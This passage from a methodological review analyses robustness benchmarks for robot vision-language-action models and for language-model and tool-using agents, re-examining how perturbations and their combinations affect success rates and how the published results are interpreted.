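LIBERO-Plus's results by suite fit this explanation. With reworded instructions, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded on 99.0% of the Object tasks in the final benchmark but only 53.2% of the Goal tasks, which all start from the same scene, so the robot can identify the task only from the instruction. Goal was also the worst suite for six of the other nine models when instructions were reworded. OpenVLA-OFT's overall language score of 79.5% averages tasks that need the instruction with tasks that don't, so it doesn't accurately represent performance on either kind.

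Fei and colleagues report that a blank instruction seriously harmed OpenVLA-OFT only on the Long suite, which is hard to reconcile with this account because one would expect Goal to suffer most. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found the expected pattern in two other models. It replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something", and π0.5 then succeeded on 72.8% of Long tasks, 56.2% of Object tasks and 10.8% of Goal tasks. π0 succeeded on 2.2% of Goal tasks.

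### Lighting and the wrist camera

OpenVLA-OFT's small drop in success under changed lighting was also less impressive than it first seemed. When Fei and colleagues blacked out all the camera images, success fell to nearly zero, so the models were using vision. They then blacked out only the outside camera, and three models that also had a wrist camera still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts. The wrist camera is close to the objects, and changes in lighting alter its images less.

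The version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera helps to show which axes this affects:

| Axis | With wrist camera | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 97.1% | 95.3% |
| Background | 92.4% | 92.5% |
| Light | 85.8% | 68.2% |
| Noise | 76.7% | 51.4% |
| Camera | 59.7% | 16.8% |

Removing the wrist camera made almost no difference on ordinary tasks or with new backgrounds, but it lowered scores by 18 to 43 points on the other three axes. Fei and colleagues trained the version without the wrist camera themselves, so differences in training may account for some of the gap. Three models that rely entirely on the outside view, OpenVLA, NORA and WorldVLA, lost 50 to 72 points when the lighting changed.

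The camera axis moves only the outside camera, so a model with a wrist camera always has one undisturbed view. If it scores higher than a model without one, the gap partly reflects its equipment, and a developer would be mistaken to read it as a better grasp of three-dimensional space. None of the three models scored close to OpenVLA-OFT's 85.8% under odd lighting when given the wrist view alone, so the outside camera must still be useful in those conditions.

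### Two changes at once

Fei and colleagues also tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes. They left out language, whose scores they considered deceptive, and ran 2,000 trials for each of the other six changes and each of the 15 pairs. Under every pair, the model did worse than their measure predicted for independent effects. They concluded that generalization is "intrinsically non-decomposable".

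Their measure starts from four success rates: *s*₀₀ with neither change, *s*₁₀ and *s*₀₁ with one change each, and *s*₁₁ with both. Dividing each by the sum of all four gives the shares *p*₀₀, *p*₁₀, *p*₀₁ and *p*₁₁, which describe how successes would be distributed if every condition had the same number of trials. The "compositional gap" is the covariance between the two changes among the successes:

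gap = *p*₁₁ − (*p*₁₀ + *p*₁₁)(*p*₀₁ + *p*₁₁).

Because the four shares add up to 1, we can write the first term as *p*₁₁(*p*₀₀ + *p*₁₀ + *p*₀₁ + *p*₁₁). Multiplying everything out and cancelling leaves

gap = *p*₁₁*p*₀₀ − *p*₁₀*p*₀₁.

The gap is zero when *s*₁₁ = *s*₁₀ × *s*₀₁ / *s*₀₀, which is the product rule from the shop example. A negative gap means the combination does worse than this rule predicts. The *LIBERO-Plus* project page describes the degradation as "multiplicative rather than additive". That can't be right if the gaps are negative, because purely multiplicative effects would give gaps of zero.

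As with the shop's Model C, whether two changes interact depends on the scale. The table below shows five of the pairs recalculated on three scales. Fei and colleagues don't list an unperturbed rate with these results, but a rate of 97.1% reproduces their published test statistics for several pairs, so the predictions assume that rate.

| Changes | Success with each alone | Product prediction | Additive prediction | Log-odds prediction | Actual success with both |
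|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background, noise | 85.8%, 71.5% | 63.1% | 60.2% | 31.1% | 51.1% |
| Background, camera | 85.8%, 57.3% | 50.6% | 46.0% | 19.4% | 37.7% |
| Layout, light | 71.8%, 82.1% | 60.7% | 56.8% | 25.8% | 57.2% |
| Robot start, noise | 39.1%, 71.5% | 28.8% | 13.5% | 4.6% | 22.2% |
| Camera, robot start | 57.3%, 39.1% | 23.1% | below zero | 2.5% | 19.1% |

All 15 pairs fall short of the product prediction, by 3 to 13 points. On the additive scale, eight pairs are above the prediction and seven are below. On the log-odds scale, every pair does better than predicted, often by 20 points or more. A tester who fitted a logistic regression to the same trials would report that two changes together do less harm than their separate effects predict.

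The shortfall from the product rule is unlikely to be due to chance. Fei and colleagues found it significant in 12 of the 15 pairs, using a chi-squared test that was too cautious. The test treated the four success counts as one sample sorted into a table and ignored the failures. If we instead use the ordinary sampling error of each success rate, all 15 pairs are significant, even after Holm's correction. This assumes that the trials are independent, but they probably reuse LIBERO's 40 tasks, in which case the real uncertainty is larger.

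A shortfall from the product rule still doesn't prove that two changes disturb the same process. As in the shop example, a mixture of tasks with different weaknesses could explain the eight pairs that lie between the two predictions, including all five that involve the robot's starting position. (For a changed camera and starting position together, the additive prediction is below zero, so any result at all would lie above it.)

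Such a mixture wouldn't normally explain the seven pairs below the additive prediction, but only two of them are well clear of sampling error. Background with noise falls 9.1 points below the prediction and background with camera falls 8.3 points below, with a standard error of about 1.8. These pairs are the study's best evidence that two changes make each other worse. A new texture may do little harm when the robot can see clearly and much more when blur or an odd angle already makes the objects hard to pick out. Attention maps in the supplement to *LIBERO-Plus* fit this idea but don't test it. In the illustrated case, the model's attention scattered more with both background and noise altered than with either change alone.

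"Intrinsically non-decomposable" is therefore too strong. The experiment shows that one model's combined losses exceed the product prediction, which is useful for estimating success in a messy kitchen. But for most of these pairs, we can't tell from the four success rates whether the model's processes are entangled.

### Difficulty levels taken from the models

Each task in LIBERO-Plus has a difficulty level from 1 to 5. To assign the levels, Fei and colleagues ran four models, OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0-fast and UniVLA, on every task. Level 1 contains the tasks that all four solved, Level 2 those that three solved, and so on up to Level 5, which contains the tasks that none solved.

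The average success of those four models must therefore be exactly 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% across the five levels. Their steady decline on the published graphs follows from the definition, so it isn't evidence that the levels measure how strong a change is. Models outside the group provide a fairer check, although some are closely related to the four. RIPT-VLA, for example, is OpenVLA-OFT with further training. Levels defined this way also can't be used to measure the size of a change, since a slight camera shift that made all four models fail would count as harder than a large one that they handled.

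Earlier filtering had a similar effect on comparisons between axes. Fei and colleagues started with 2,000 candidates per axis, removed tasks that all or most of their baseline models solved, and then balanced the rest across components. They kept 1,601 noise tasks but only 1,076 background tasks. Removing easy tasks makes differences between models easier to see, but a score on the remaining tasks no longer estimates how often a typical background change causes a failure.

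### What retraining changed

If a failure profile identifies real weaknesses, training aimed at one of them should improve that axis more than the others. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes. They compared it with a version that had trained on all four original suites:

| Axis | Before | After | Variation in the new training data |
|---|---|---|---|
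| Camera | 55.6% | 92.8% | yes |
| Noise | 78.6% | 89.3% | yes |
| Layout | 68.7% | 77.6% | extra objects only |
| Robot start | 21.7% | 30.3% | none |
| Language | 81.0% | 85.8% | yes |
| Background | 91.0% | 93.9% | yes |
| Light | 92.7% | 94.9% | yes |

The camera score rose by 37.2 points and the robot-start score by 8.6, because the new data contained no varied starting positions. Fei and colleagues made the data by replaying LIBERO's recorded movements in altered scenes and keeping the runs that succeeded. This works when only the lights or the camera change, but the same movements from a different starting position would usually miss the object. Robot start is therefore an untreated control, and its modest gain suggests that most of the improvement on the camera axis came from the camera variation and not from extra training in general.

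The 92.8% is less impressive as evidence of a general ability to handle new viewpoints, because the camera angles in the training data were only 5 degrees away from those in the test. Training on reworded instructions did not solve most of the language problem. On the Goal suite, where the instruction matters most, success with reworded instructions rose from 47.6% to 55.1%.

A second training method also produced a selective improvement. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) reports a method for making models less sensitive to irrelevant visual details. The resulting model scored 50.8% overall on LIBERO-Plus, below OpenVLA-OFT, but the breakdown by axis shows that it became much less brittle under visual changes. It remained weak under changes to language and the robot's starting state, which the method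 was not meant to address.

### Newer models on the same test

Scores have risen since the first LIBERO-Plus results. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists π0.5 at 84.6% overall and OpenVLA-OFT at 71.4%.

In October 2026, Ma, Chen and colleagues published results for the model ABot-M0 in *RoboSeed*. They trained it on ordinary LIBERO data, where it succeeded in 96.75% of attempts, and then ran it on all 10,030 altered tasks without further training. It succeeded on 80.03%, about the same as the OpenVLA-OFT that Fei and colleagues had retrained on altered scenes. Its scores by axis were 94.9% for light, 94.1% for background, 90.2% for noise, 83.9% for language, 79.1% for layout, 65.7% for camera and 60.8% for robot start.

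Robot start and camera are still the weakest axes a year later. Ma and colleagues caution that the categories differ in the difficulty and composition of their changes, so the scores don't establish causes. When two quite different models do worst on the same axes, the reason may be the settings chosen for those axes rather than a lasting problem with geometry in robot models.

Comparing two models on the same axis avoids this difficulty. On the final benchmark, ABot-M0 beats the older OpenVLA-OFT by 29 points on robot start, 14 on noise and 9 on camera, but by only 4 on language and 1 on background. Robot start is ABot-M0's lowest score but its largest improvement over OpenVLA-OFT. A developer choosing between the two for a robot that starts work from varied positions would look at the improvement, while one deciding what to fix next in ABot-M0 would look at the low score.

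Ma and colleagues ran each altered task once, so their results don't show whether the model would succeed on the same task again. They found duplicate results for 101 tasks, three of which had conflicting outcomes. They kept the latest run of each and calculated that the total would be between 80.01% and 80.04% whichever runs they kept.

There is much less evidence from physical robots. Fei and colleagues had a real robot pick up cookies, and its success rate fell from 66.7% to 26.7% when they changed either the background or the camera. Rewording the instruction reduced it the least, by 20 points. The published rates are consistent with only five attempts at each of three levels, or 15 per axis. With so few attempts, even a fall from ten successes to four gives *p* = 0.07 in Fisher's exact test. The results are therefore very weak evidence about which axes matter most on the real robot,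 or whether background matters more there than in simulation.

### Separating the words for actions and objects

LIBERO-Plus treats language as one axis, but Kim and colleagues divided it into the wording of the action and the wording of the object. The object's name can stay the same, gain a descriptive word or be replaced by one of two kinds of synonym. The action's wording can stay the same or change in ten ways, from a different verb to a polite question or a hint. One of the 44 combinations is the original instruction, which leaves 43 types of paraphrase. Most types have about 100 examples, for a total of 4,092 instructions.

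The benchmark uses only the Goal suite, so models can't recognise the task from the scene. Scores fell sharply for all seven model configurations that Kim and colleagues tested. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 fell the least, from 98.8% to 76.0%, and VLA-Adapter fell the most, from 98.2% to 46.3%. OpenVLA-OFT fell from 97.9% to 64.7%, and training it on all four suites instead of Goal alone made almost no difference to the drop.

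Success fell most when the instruction replaced an object's name with a synonym, such as "range" for "stove". Depending on the model, it was 20 to 51 points lower than with the original name. This supports the keyword explanation that Fei and colleagues had rejected. Replacing keywords lowers success only slightly on average across LIBERO because many tasks don't need them. On the Goal suite, the robot does need the instruction, and the models seem to depend on familiar names.

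Kim and colleagues conclude that object names are the main bottleneck, but the wording of the action also matters a lot. Success fell from 82.7% with the original action wording to about 48% when the instruction was a question or hint, a loss of around 35 points that is well within the spread for synonyms. A hint, such as a remark that the soup is cold, also differs more from an order than "range" does from "stove", so the ranking depends partly on which changes the testers chose. To allow for such differences, Kim and colleagues propose a score called PRIDE, which gives more credit for success on paraphrases that differ more from the original in keywords and grammar. VLA-Adapter's score falls from 46.3 to 36.1 on this measure because it succeeded mostly on the easier paraphrases.

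They also sorted the robots' failures into mistakes in planning and mistakes in execution. For each task, they averaged the paths of the successful attempts and measured how far each failed path was from that average. A failure counted as a mistake in execution if its path was no further from the average than the most distant success, and otherwise as a mistake in planning. Between 79.5% and 95.5% of failures counted as planning mistakes. This is consistent with robots misreading the instruction and heading for the wrong object. The measure probably overstates the share of planning mistakes somewhat, because a robot that reached for the right object, knocked it over and then wandered would also end up far from the average path.

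### Adding each change on top of the last

Wang, Zhang and colleagues object in *LIBERO-X* that benchmarks such as LIBERO-Plus mostly vary one thing at a time, whereas a robot in a real home encounters new positions, objects and phrasings together. They also consider difficulty levels based on models' results biased and hard to interpret. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes, but only with one model and outside the main benchmark, so the objection is fair for the scores most people quote.

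Wang and colleagues built five levels, each of which keeps the earlier changes and adds another. They trained five models on 2,520 new demonstrations by human operators and tested them at every level:

| Level | What it adds | π0.5 | Average of five models | Share of remaining successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | small shifts in position | 65.2% | 39.4% | – |
| 2 | larger shifts | 53.2% | 29.6% | 25% |
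| 3 | rearranged scenes, swapped objects | 36.0% | 17.0% | 43% |
| 4 | unfamiliar or confusing objects | 24.1% | 11.5% | 32% |
| 5 | reworded instructions | 18.0% | 8.2% | 28% |

The meaning of these levels doesn't depend on any model's results, and they show how quickly success can disappear when ordinary changes accumulate. *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports similar difficulty with LIBERO-Gen, a benchmark whose levels include new combinations of familiar elements. π0.5 was again the best model, scoring 64.0% on new spatial combinations and 21.2% on new task combinations.

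However, cumulative levels make causes harder to find than separate axes do. Wang and colleagues call the drop from rewording modest, at 3.3 points compared with 9.8 for the larger shifts in position. But by Level 5 the models' success rate could fall by only another 11.5 points. Rewording removed 28% of their remaining successes, slightly more than the 25% that the larger shifts removed. No level tests reworded instructions in an otherwise familiar scene, so the results can't show how much rewording lowers performance by itself or how much it does so only in combination with other changes.

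LIBERO-X also includes a test of Fei and colleagues' LIBERO-Plus training data. OpenVLA-OFT scored 29.0% at Level 1 after training on the LIBERO-X demonstrations, but 0.9% after training on the much larger LIBERO-Plus set. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the variety of movements, since the LIBERO-Plus data replay the same recorded paths in altered scenes. Variety may well be important, but the comparison doesn't isolate it, because Level 1 closely resembles the scenes in the LIBERO-X training data and so was more familiar to the model trained on them. A fairer test would train one model on varied movements and another on replayed ones in the same set of scenes, then run both in scenes that neither had seen.

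## What have tests of language models and tool-using agents shown?

Changing a prompt takes far less work than changing a simulated kitchen, so researchers can test language models under many more combinations of conditions than they can test robots. In *Mind the instructions*, Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023) asked the same 600 questions under 1,536 combinations of conditions. Each question gave a passage and a claim, and the model had to decide whether the passage supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. The prompt also contained a few worked examples.

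The axes were a mixture of changes that should help and changes that a robust model should ignore. There were four model sizes and three ways of choosing the examples' answers (balanced, random or all the same). Seven more axes had two levels each:

- whether the model had extra training in following instructions
- whether the prompt had two examples or five
- whether the question came with an instruction that worked well or badly
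- which of two similar instructions it used
- whether the examples used the same instruction as the question or a mixture
- whether the examples came from the same task or a different one
- whether the researchers applied calibration, a correction for a model's habit of favouring one answer

That makes 4 × 3 × 2⁷ = 1,536 combinations.

Weber and colleagues estimated main effects by fitting the regression accuracy = *β*₀ + *β*₁*λ* separately for each axis and model size. When *λ* is coded 0 or 1 and every combination is run once, *β*₁ is the main effect as the shop's testers calculated it. Weber and colleagues then used ANOVA to test for two-way and three-way interactions, with a Bonferroni-corrected significance threshold of 0.00059.

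The quality of the instruction had by far the largest main effect. Calibration lowered average accuracy for every model size except the smallest, but it had eight significant interactions, more than any other axis. The smallest models got their best results when calibration was combined with certain instructions and examples from another task. All three significant three-way interactions included both calibration and instruction quality. If testers had varied one axis at a time, their conclusion about calibration would have depended on which prompt they started from.

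The ranking of the axes is less reliable. Weber and colleagues first tried 15 instructions on the same models, then used the two best and two worst as the levels of instruction quality. This made a large effect of instruction quality almost certain, and they chose no other axis's levels this way. They also treated axes with few significant interactions, such as the number of examples, as safe to interpret alone, although a strict significance threshold can miss interactions that matter. The models were LLaMA and Alpaca, both from early 2023, so the effect sizes are now mainly of historical interest.

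### New numbers and irrelevant words

GSM-Symbolic, the 2024 benchmark of templated word problems that Qiu later analysed, varied one feature of a problem at a time. Researchers at Apple generated 50 versions of each of 100 problems, with new names and numbers, and reported that models did worse when only the numbers changed. In a separate test, adding a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer lowered accuracy by up to 65%.

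The claim about numbers is based on comparing a model's score on the 100 original problems with its average over the new versions. The original score is noisy because it comes from a single version of each problem. Given the 2.7-point standard deviation that Qiu measured, a small model's original score is good evidence of a real drop only if it is more than five points above the average. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, so even a real drop doesn't prove that a model had memorised the originals. The effect of the irrelevant clause is much too large for sampling error to explain.

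Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, made a smaller change, adding one word to the end of each of 900 questions. The questions came from GSM8K and two tests of general and scientific knowledge, with 300 from each. The added word was polite ("please"), random ("banana") or offensive to one of three degrees. In the main test, they varied only the type of word and forced seven models to answer with a single token. They also repeated the test, allowing answers of any length.

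| Model | One token: no added word | Random | Most offensive | Any length: no added word | Random | Most offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 64.7% | 60.3% | 62.0% | 76.2% | 74.6% | 75.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 59.1% | 45.9% | 46.9% | 79.4% | 77.7% | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.9% | 30.4% | 30.8% | 38.2% | 34.3% | 37.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 28.7% | 25.1% | 26.1% | 39.1% | 38.3% | 38.9% |
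| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 26.0% | 19.5% | 22.1% | 30.8% | 30.4% | 29.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.4% | 15.7% | 15.6% | 13.3% | 11.1% | 12.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11.1% | 10.0% | 11.8% | 18.0% | 17.8% | 16.4% |

The results of Shimgekar and colleagues give no reason to think that offensive words lower a model's accuracy more than random words do. The paper concludes that toxicity makes models less accurate, because accuracy fell as the offensive words got stronger in four of the seven models. But the random words, which control for the effect of editing the prompt at all, lowered accuracy more than the most offensive words did in six of the seven models when answers were one token long.

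Most of the damage also depends on the answer format. With one-token answers, 24 of the 35 comparisons with the unaltered prompt were significant. With answers of any length, only four were, and only one of those, the effect of random words on Qwen2.5-7B, would survive Holm's correction. A random word lowered Gemini-2.5-Flash's score by 13 points with one-token answers and by less than two with answers of any length. The added word and the answer format therefore interact, and reporting only the one-token results would greatly overstate the risk to ordinary users.

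GPT-5-nano already solved nearly all of GSM8K's grade-school arithmetic problems, so the test could reveal little about the effect of adding a word. The model got 94.8% right with no added word and 95.0% with the most offensive words. A single word is also a milder distraction than GSM-Symbolic's extra clause, so these results don't show that newer models can now handle such clauses.

The researchers also looked inside three small models for parts whose activity changed when they added a word. They labelled the parts that varied most "variant" and those that varied least "core". The activity of variant parts changed by 202% on average and that of core parts by 41%, but sorting the parts by how much they varied nearly guarantees such a gap. The parts' influence on the answer is a better test because it wasn't used to sort them. On that measure the gap was much smaller, with 49% for variant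 parts and 40% for core parts.

### Shuffled words in five languages

Making two changes to a text, separately and together, can test whether a model uses one kind of clue when another is missing. In Russian, for instance, word endings show who did what to whom, so a model that understood them might cope with scrambled word order. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (Feldman, Barak and Peng, 2026) tested this with mBERT and XLM-R, two older multilingual models that predict hidden words.

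The researchers varied word order and word form independently. They kept the original order, shuffled only the content words, or shuffled all the words. They also either kept each word as it was or replaced it with its dictionary form, so that "books" became "book". They used every combination of these settings. In a further condition, they swapped words with others that depend on them grammatically, but they never combined this with dictionary forms. Each condition had about 300 sentences per language.

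Shuffling all the words brought accuracy close to zero in all five languages. Feldman and colleagues used subtraction to measure how shuffling interacted with replacing words by their dictionary forms. In four languages, the two changes together did less harm than the sum of their separate harms. The researchers said this was compatible with word order and word endings carrying overlapping information, but warned that scores near zero distort the measure. For XLM-R in Russian, adding the separate harms predicts an accuracy of 1.3 + 12.6 − 29.3 = −15.4%, but accuracy cannot fall below zero.

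Shuffling only the content words leaves more room above zero. The last two columns of this table apply the additive and product rules to XLM-R's published scores:

| Language | Original | Shuffled content words | Dictionary forms | Both changes | Additive prediction | Product prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 33.8% | 19.5% | 15.0% | 7.8% | 0.7% | 8.7% |
| English | 30.3% | 16.6% | 21.8% | 12.3% | 8.1% | 11.9% |
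| Spanish | 33.8% | 17.5% | 18.1% | 9.5% | 1.8% | 9.4% |
| Russian | 29.3% | 14.7% | 12.6% | 6.8% | below zero | 6.3% |
| Chinese | 32.5% | 15.0% | 33.3% | 15.0% | 15.8% | 15.4% |

The product rule is correct to within one percentage point in every language, and the same is true for mBERT. Shuffling removed about the same share of successes whether or not the words had their endings. There is therefore no interaction on a logarithmic scale, and the scores don't support the idea that the clues overlap. They also don't show that the models used endings to make up for lost word order, because shuffling would then have done more harm once the endings were gone.

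Feldman and colleagues also conclude that word order is the dominant clue, but that conclusion depends on how much they shuffled. Full shuffling moved over 90% of the words, while replacing words with their dictionary forms changed 19% to 56% of them in the four languages other than Chinese. Shuffling only the content words moved 16% to 27% of the words, and in German it hurt both models' performance less than using dictionary forms did. Using dictionary forms also changes the correct answer, because the model must supply a dictionary form itself.

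The researchers left Turkish out of the main tables because of floor effects. Turkish builds long words from many parts, and the models rarely reconstructed a whole one even in an unaltered sentence, which left only 108 usable sentences for mBERT and 152 for XLM-R. Leaving Turkish out was the right decision, but it means the study can't show whether the pattern holds in the language where word endings carry the most information.

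### Are a benchmark's axes really separate?

A benchmark can have many axes that all measure much the same thing. In *LatentMD*, Lee and Kang (2026) examined whether this was true of their own test, which concerns Markdown, a simple way of formatting text. In Markdown, a line of three backticks starts a code block and another ends it. If a model puts a whole document inside one block, and the document contains its own code blocks, the first inner closing line also closes the outer block. Using a longer line of backticks for the outer block prevents this.

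The main test combined three instructions about the outer block (forbidden, not mentioned or required) with four kinds of inner content, using 180 tasks for each of the 12 combinations. When the prompt required an outer block, nine models got the boundaries wrong in 95.5% of responses. When the prompt forbade one and the model complied, the error rate was 8.1%. Switching the outer marks from backticks to tildes, which the inner marks can't close, raised the share of correct boundaries from 7.2% to 37.0%. This supports the explanation that identical marks cause the errors more than nesting itself does.

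In Lee and Kang's headline result, 38.0% of responses had acceptable content but broken boundaries, averaged over a grid in which a third of the prompts require the hardest condition. On 248 requests from logs of real conversations, 16 models broke the boundaries in only 2.0% of responses. The grid is good for finding the cause, but its average doesn't estimate how often users encounter the problem.

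To check whether their axes were separate, Lee and Kang calculated ten measures for each of the 16 models, such as its failure rate with a required outer block or after an explicit warning. They then calculated the rank correlation between each pair of measures. A correlation of 1 means that two measures put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The median size of the 45 correlations was 0.36, and only four reached 0.70. They grouped measures connected by correlations of at least 0.70, which gave seven groups, and merged two that concerned similar skills. They concluded that the benchmark has six distinct dimensions.

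A different set of models could easily produce a number of groups other than six. With only 16 models, a correlation of 0.36 is compatible with true values from about −0.2 to 0.7. Scores on some measures also barely varied. Twelve models failed every time on choosing a long enough outer line, and 13 failed at least 94% of the time with a required outer block. A measure on which nearly all models tie can't correlate strongly with anything, even if it draws on the same skill. Correlations across models also differ from evidence of selective influence, which concerns what a change does within one model.

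Comparisons between particular models are more convincing. When the prompt required an outer block, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 99.6% of the time and GLM-4.7 failed 98.0%. When the prompt also contained a warning or hint, Opus failed 21.3% of the time and GLM 97.4%. Opus could evidently apply the rule when reminded, while GLM mostly couldn't.

Adding levels to an axis revealed something similar about Claude Sonnet 5, the only one of the 16 models that did much better than the rest with a required outer block. It chose a longer outer line 86.1% of the time when the inner marks had three backticks, but only 6.2% of the time when they had four. With 144 prompts at each level, chance can't explain the difference. The model had apparently learned what to do in the usual case without learning the general rule.

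### When one mistake causes the next

An agent acts in several steps, so an early error can cause later ones, and the last error in the transcript may be far from the first. Suppose a task takes ten steps and the agent can't recover from a mistake. If it completes each step with probability 0.95, independently of the others, it finishes the task about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A perturbation that lowers the probability to 0.90 reduces this to about 35%, so a five-point loss at each step becomes a 25-point loss overall.

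*ToolRobustBench*, published in August 2026, limits this problem by testing one tool call at a time. Suppose the shop's assistant has one tool that looks up orders and another that tracks parcels. To answer a question about the cost of order 1042, it has to pick the first tool, enter the number and read the result correctly. The benchmark divides such a call into five stages:

| Stage | What the model has to do | Changes aimed at this stage |
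|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool selection | Pick the right tool | New tool names, tools that resemble one another |
| 2. Schema grounding | Understand each tool's description and input format | Vaguer descriptions, indirect requests |
| 3. Argument binding | Enter the right values | Vague, distracting or contradictory requests |
| 4. Handling the result | Interpret returned data and error messages | Missing or false data, timeouts, conflicting status reports |
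| 5. Whole task | Return the correct final result | None of its own |

The 14 types of change fall into four families, which alter the tools' interface, the user's request, the returned data or the conditions while the tool runs. Each type has three severities. The researchers took 16 tools from a set of 40 and wrote 48 base tasks. They ran every task with every type and severity, one type at a time. Including runs with no changes, this produced 15,456 results from seven models, among them Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each tool returns a fixed result, so an outside service can't change the answers between runs.

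The models succeeded on 97.9% of unperturbed tasks. Perturbations lowered this to 86.9% at light severity, 72.4% at medium and 49.1% at heavy. The averages for each family, with the range across models, were:

| What changed | Average success | Range | Most common source of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool interface | 91.8% | 86% to 97% | wrong tool (89.1%) |
| User's request | 77.3% | 70% to 81% | wrong tool (89.9%) |
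| Running conditions | 68.8% | 62% to 75% | runtime failure (97.6%) |
| Returned data | 45.5% | 32% to 57% | incorrect argument (91.7%) |

Every model did worst on the family of changes to returned data, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual model. Part of the low average comes from tasks that may have had no solution. The hardest type of change removed parts of the returned data, and success on it averaged 14.2%. A human judge reviewed 60 of these cases and found the correct answer at least partly recoverable in all 20 light cases, 14 of the 20 medium ones and seven of the 20 heavy ones. No model could have solved the other 13 heavy cases, however well it understood the data. Without this type, the family's average rises to about 56%, which is still the lowest of the four families.

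DeepSeek-V4-Flash's drop on returned data is also smaller than the benchmark's formula suggests. The model scored 31.9% with altered data, 43 points below its 75.0% on the unperturbed tasks that the researchers ran as the baseline for this family. The formula gives a drop of 61 points because it uses the model's score on unperturbed tasks overall, which was 92.7%.

With 48 tasks per condition, a comparison for one model and one type of change can detect a 20-point drop but will often miss a 10-point one. The tasks are also related, because they use only 16 tools. The large gaps between families are reliable, but gaps between models as small as the one between Claude Sonnet 4.6 (76.6% overall) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro (74.9%) shouldn't be used to rank them.

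### Tracing a failure to its source

When a tool call fails, the scoring program first identifies the visible symptom. It checks in a fixed order whether the model made a call, used a valid format, named an existing tool, picked the right tool, supplied every required value, and supplied the correct values. It then checks whether the rest of the task succeeded.

The program then checks the symptom against two lists for the family of change the testers applied. The first contains the failures that the change should cause directly, and the second contains the later errors that those failures could lead to. If the symptom is on the second list, the program records the earliest stage that could have caused it as the source. For example, after the testers rename the shop's tools, the assistant might pick the parcel tracker by mistake and fill in a parcel number. The symptom is a wrong value, but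 the program records the wrong tool as the source.

The program records a boundary violation when the source of a failure is outside what the family of perturbations should affect. This happened in 10.9% of failures with altered interfaces, 6.9% with altered data, 4.3% with altered requests and 0.6% with altered running conditions. These rates are partly a product of the program's rule, which uses the testers' choice of perturbation and a list of the failures expected from it. The low rates are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that each perturbation affected only its own stage.

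When running conditions were altered, the program named runtime failure, which the perturbation was meant to cause, as the source of 97.6% of failures. In 63.8% of failures, the source it assigned differed from the symptom. So in at least 61% of failures, the program named runtime failure as the source although the symptom was something else. Those labels may often be correct, but they aren't independent evidence that the perturbation left earlier stages unaffected.

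Altered requests are a clearer case of a change that affects more than one stage, because a model uses the request both to choose a tool and to fill in its values. The benchmark's diagram shows them acting on the second and third stages, but about nine in ten of the resulting failures began with the wrong tool. A tester who labelled this axis "argument binding" would therefore send developers to the wrong stage. The error labels can mislead too. The leaderboard lists "incorrect argument" as the main failure of all seven models, although most of these errors came from misreading the data returned after the call.

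The researchers also checked the attributions by working out whether correcting the recorded source would have rescued the task in 98 failures. It would have in 71. In 48 of those, the source was the only thing wrong, so correcting it was bound to work. Among the 50 failures with more than one error, the correction would have rescued 23.

They also tried two repairs on GPT-5.4-mini, with 30 tasks each. Adding familiar names beside the altered tool names raised its successes from 21 to 30. This largely undoes the perturbation, so it confirms that the names caused the failures but reveals little about how the model processes them. Asking the model to reason step by step about the values to enter left its successes on altered requests at 21. That is expected if most of those failures began with the choice of tool, although 30 tasks can't rule out a modest benefit.

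### Two faults in one call

The benchmark also tested five pairs of changes from different families, at medium and heavy severity, with only 16 tasks per model for each combination. Success was usually lower with both changes than with the more harmful one alone. That comparison can't show that the changes interact, because two harmful changes should do more damage together than either does alone, even if they act separately.

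The additive and product rules are better standards. The table shows averages over the five pairs and seven models, calculated by assuming the overall unperturbed success rate of 97.9%.

| | Medium severity | Heavy severity |
|---|---|---|
| More harmful change alone | 62.1% | 29.2% |
| Less harmful change alone | 88.7% | 72.2% |
| Additive prediction | 52.9% | 3.5% |
| Product prediction, approximate | 56.3% | 21.5% |
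| Actual success with both | 44.8% | 20.0% |

At heavy severity, the combined result is close to the product prediction. At medium severity, it is eight points below even the additive prediction, which suggests that the changes worsened each other's effects. The evidence is modest because the separate changes were tested on 48 tasks per condition and the combinations on 16, so differences between tasks could account for part of the gap. The researchers also left out combinations in which nearly every run failed, so the five pairs don't represent all the ways faults can combine.

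### Agents on altered websites

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StressWeb*, tested longer tasks, such as filling in forms and searching for products on ten artificial websites. They divided an agent's work into perceiving the page, selecting an action and executing it, and aimed two perturbations at each stage. Eight models attempted 149 tasks in seven settings, with one perturbation at a time and a limit of 100 steps. Scripts checked several milestones in each task, and the score is the share of milestones passed. Averaging the published results over the eight models gives:

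| Setting | Stage it targets | Milestones passed | Steps used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | none | 53.9% | 62 |
| Page code cluttered with decoys | perception | 49.9% | 64 |
| Text resized, rotated or moved | perception | 45.8% | 64 |
| Actions fail at random, 35% of the time | execution | 46.2% | 67 |
| Pop-up windows | execution | 43.0% | 73 |
| Some buttons need a double click, and the page says so | action selection | 31.3% | 87 |
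| Some buttons need a double click, with no notice | action selection | 26.2% | 91 |

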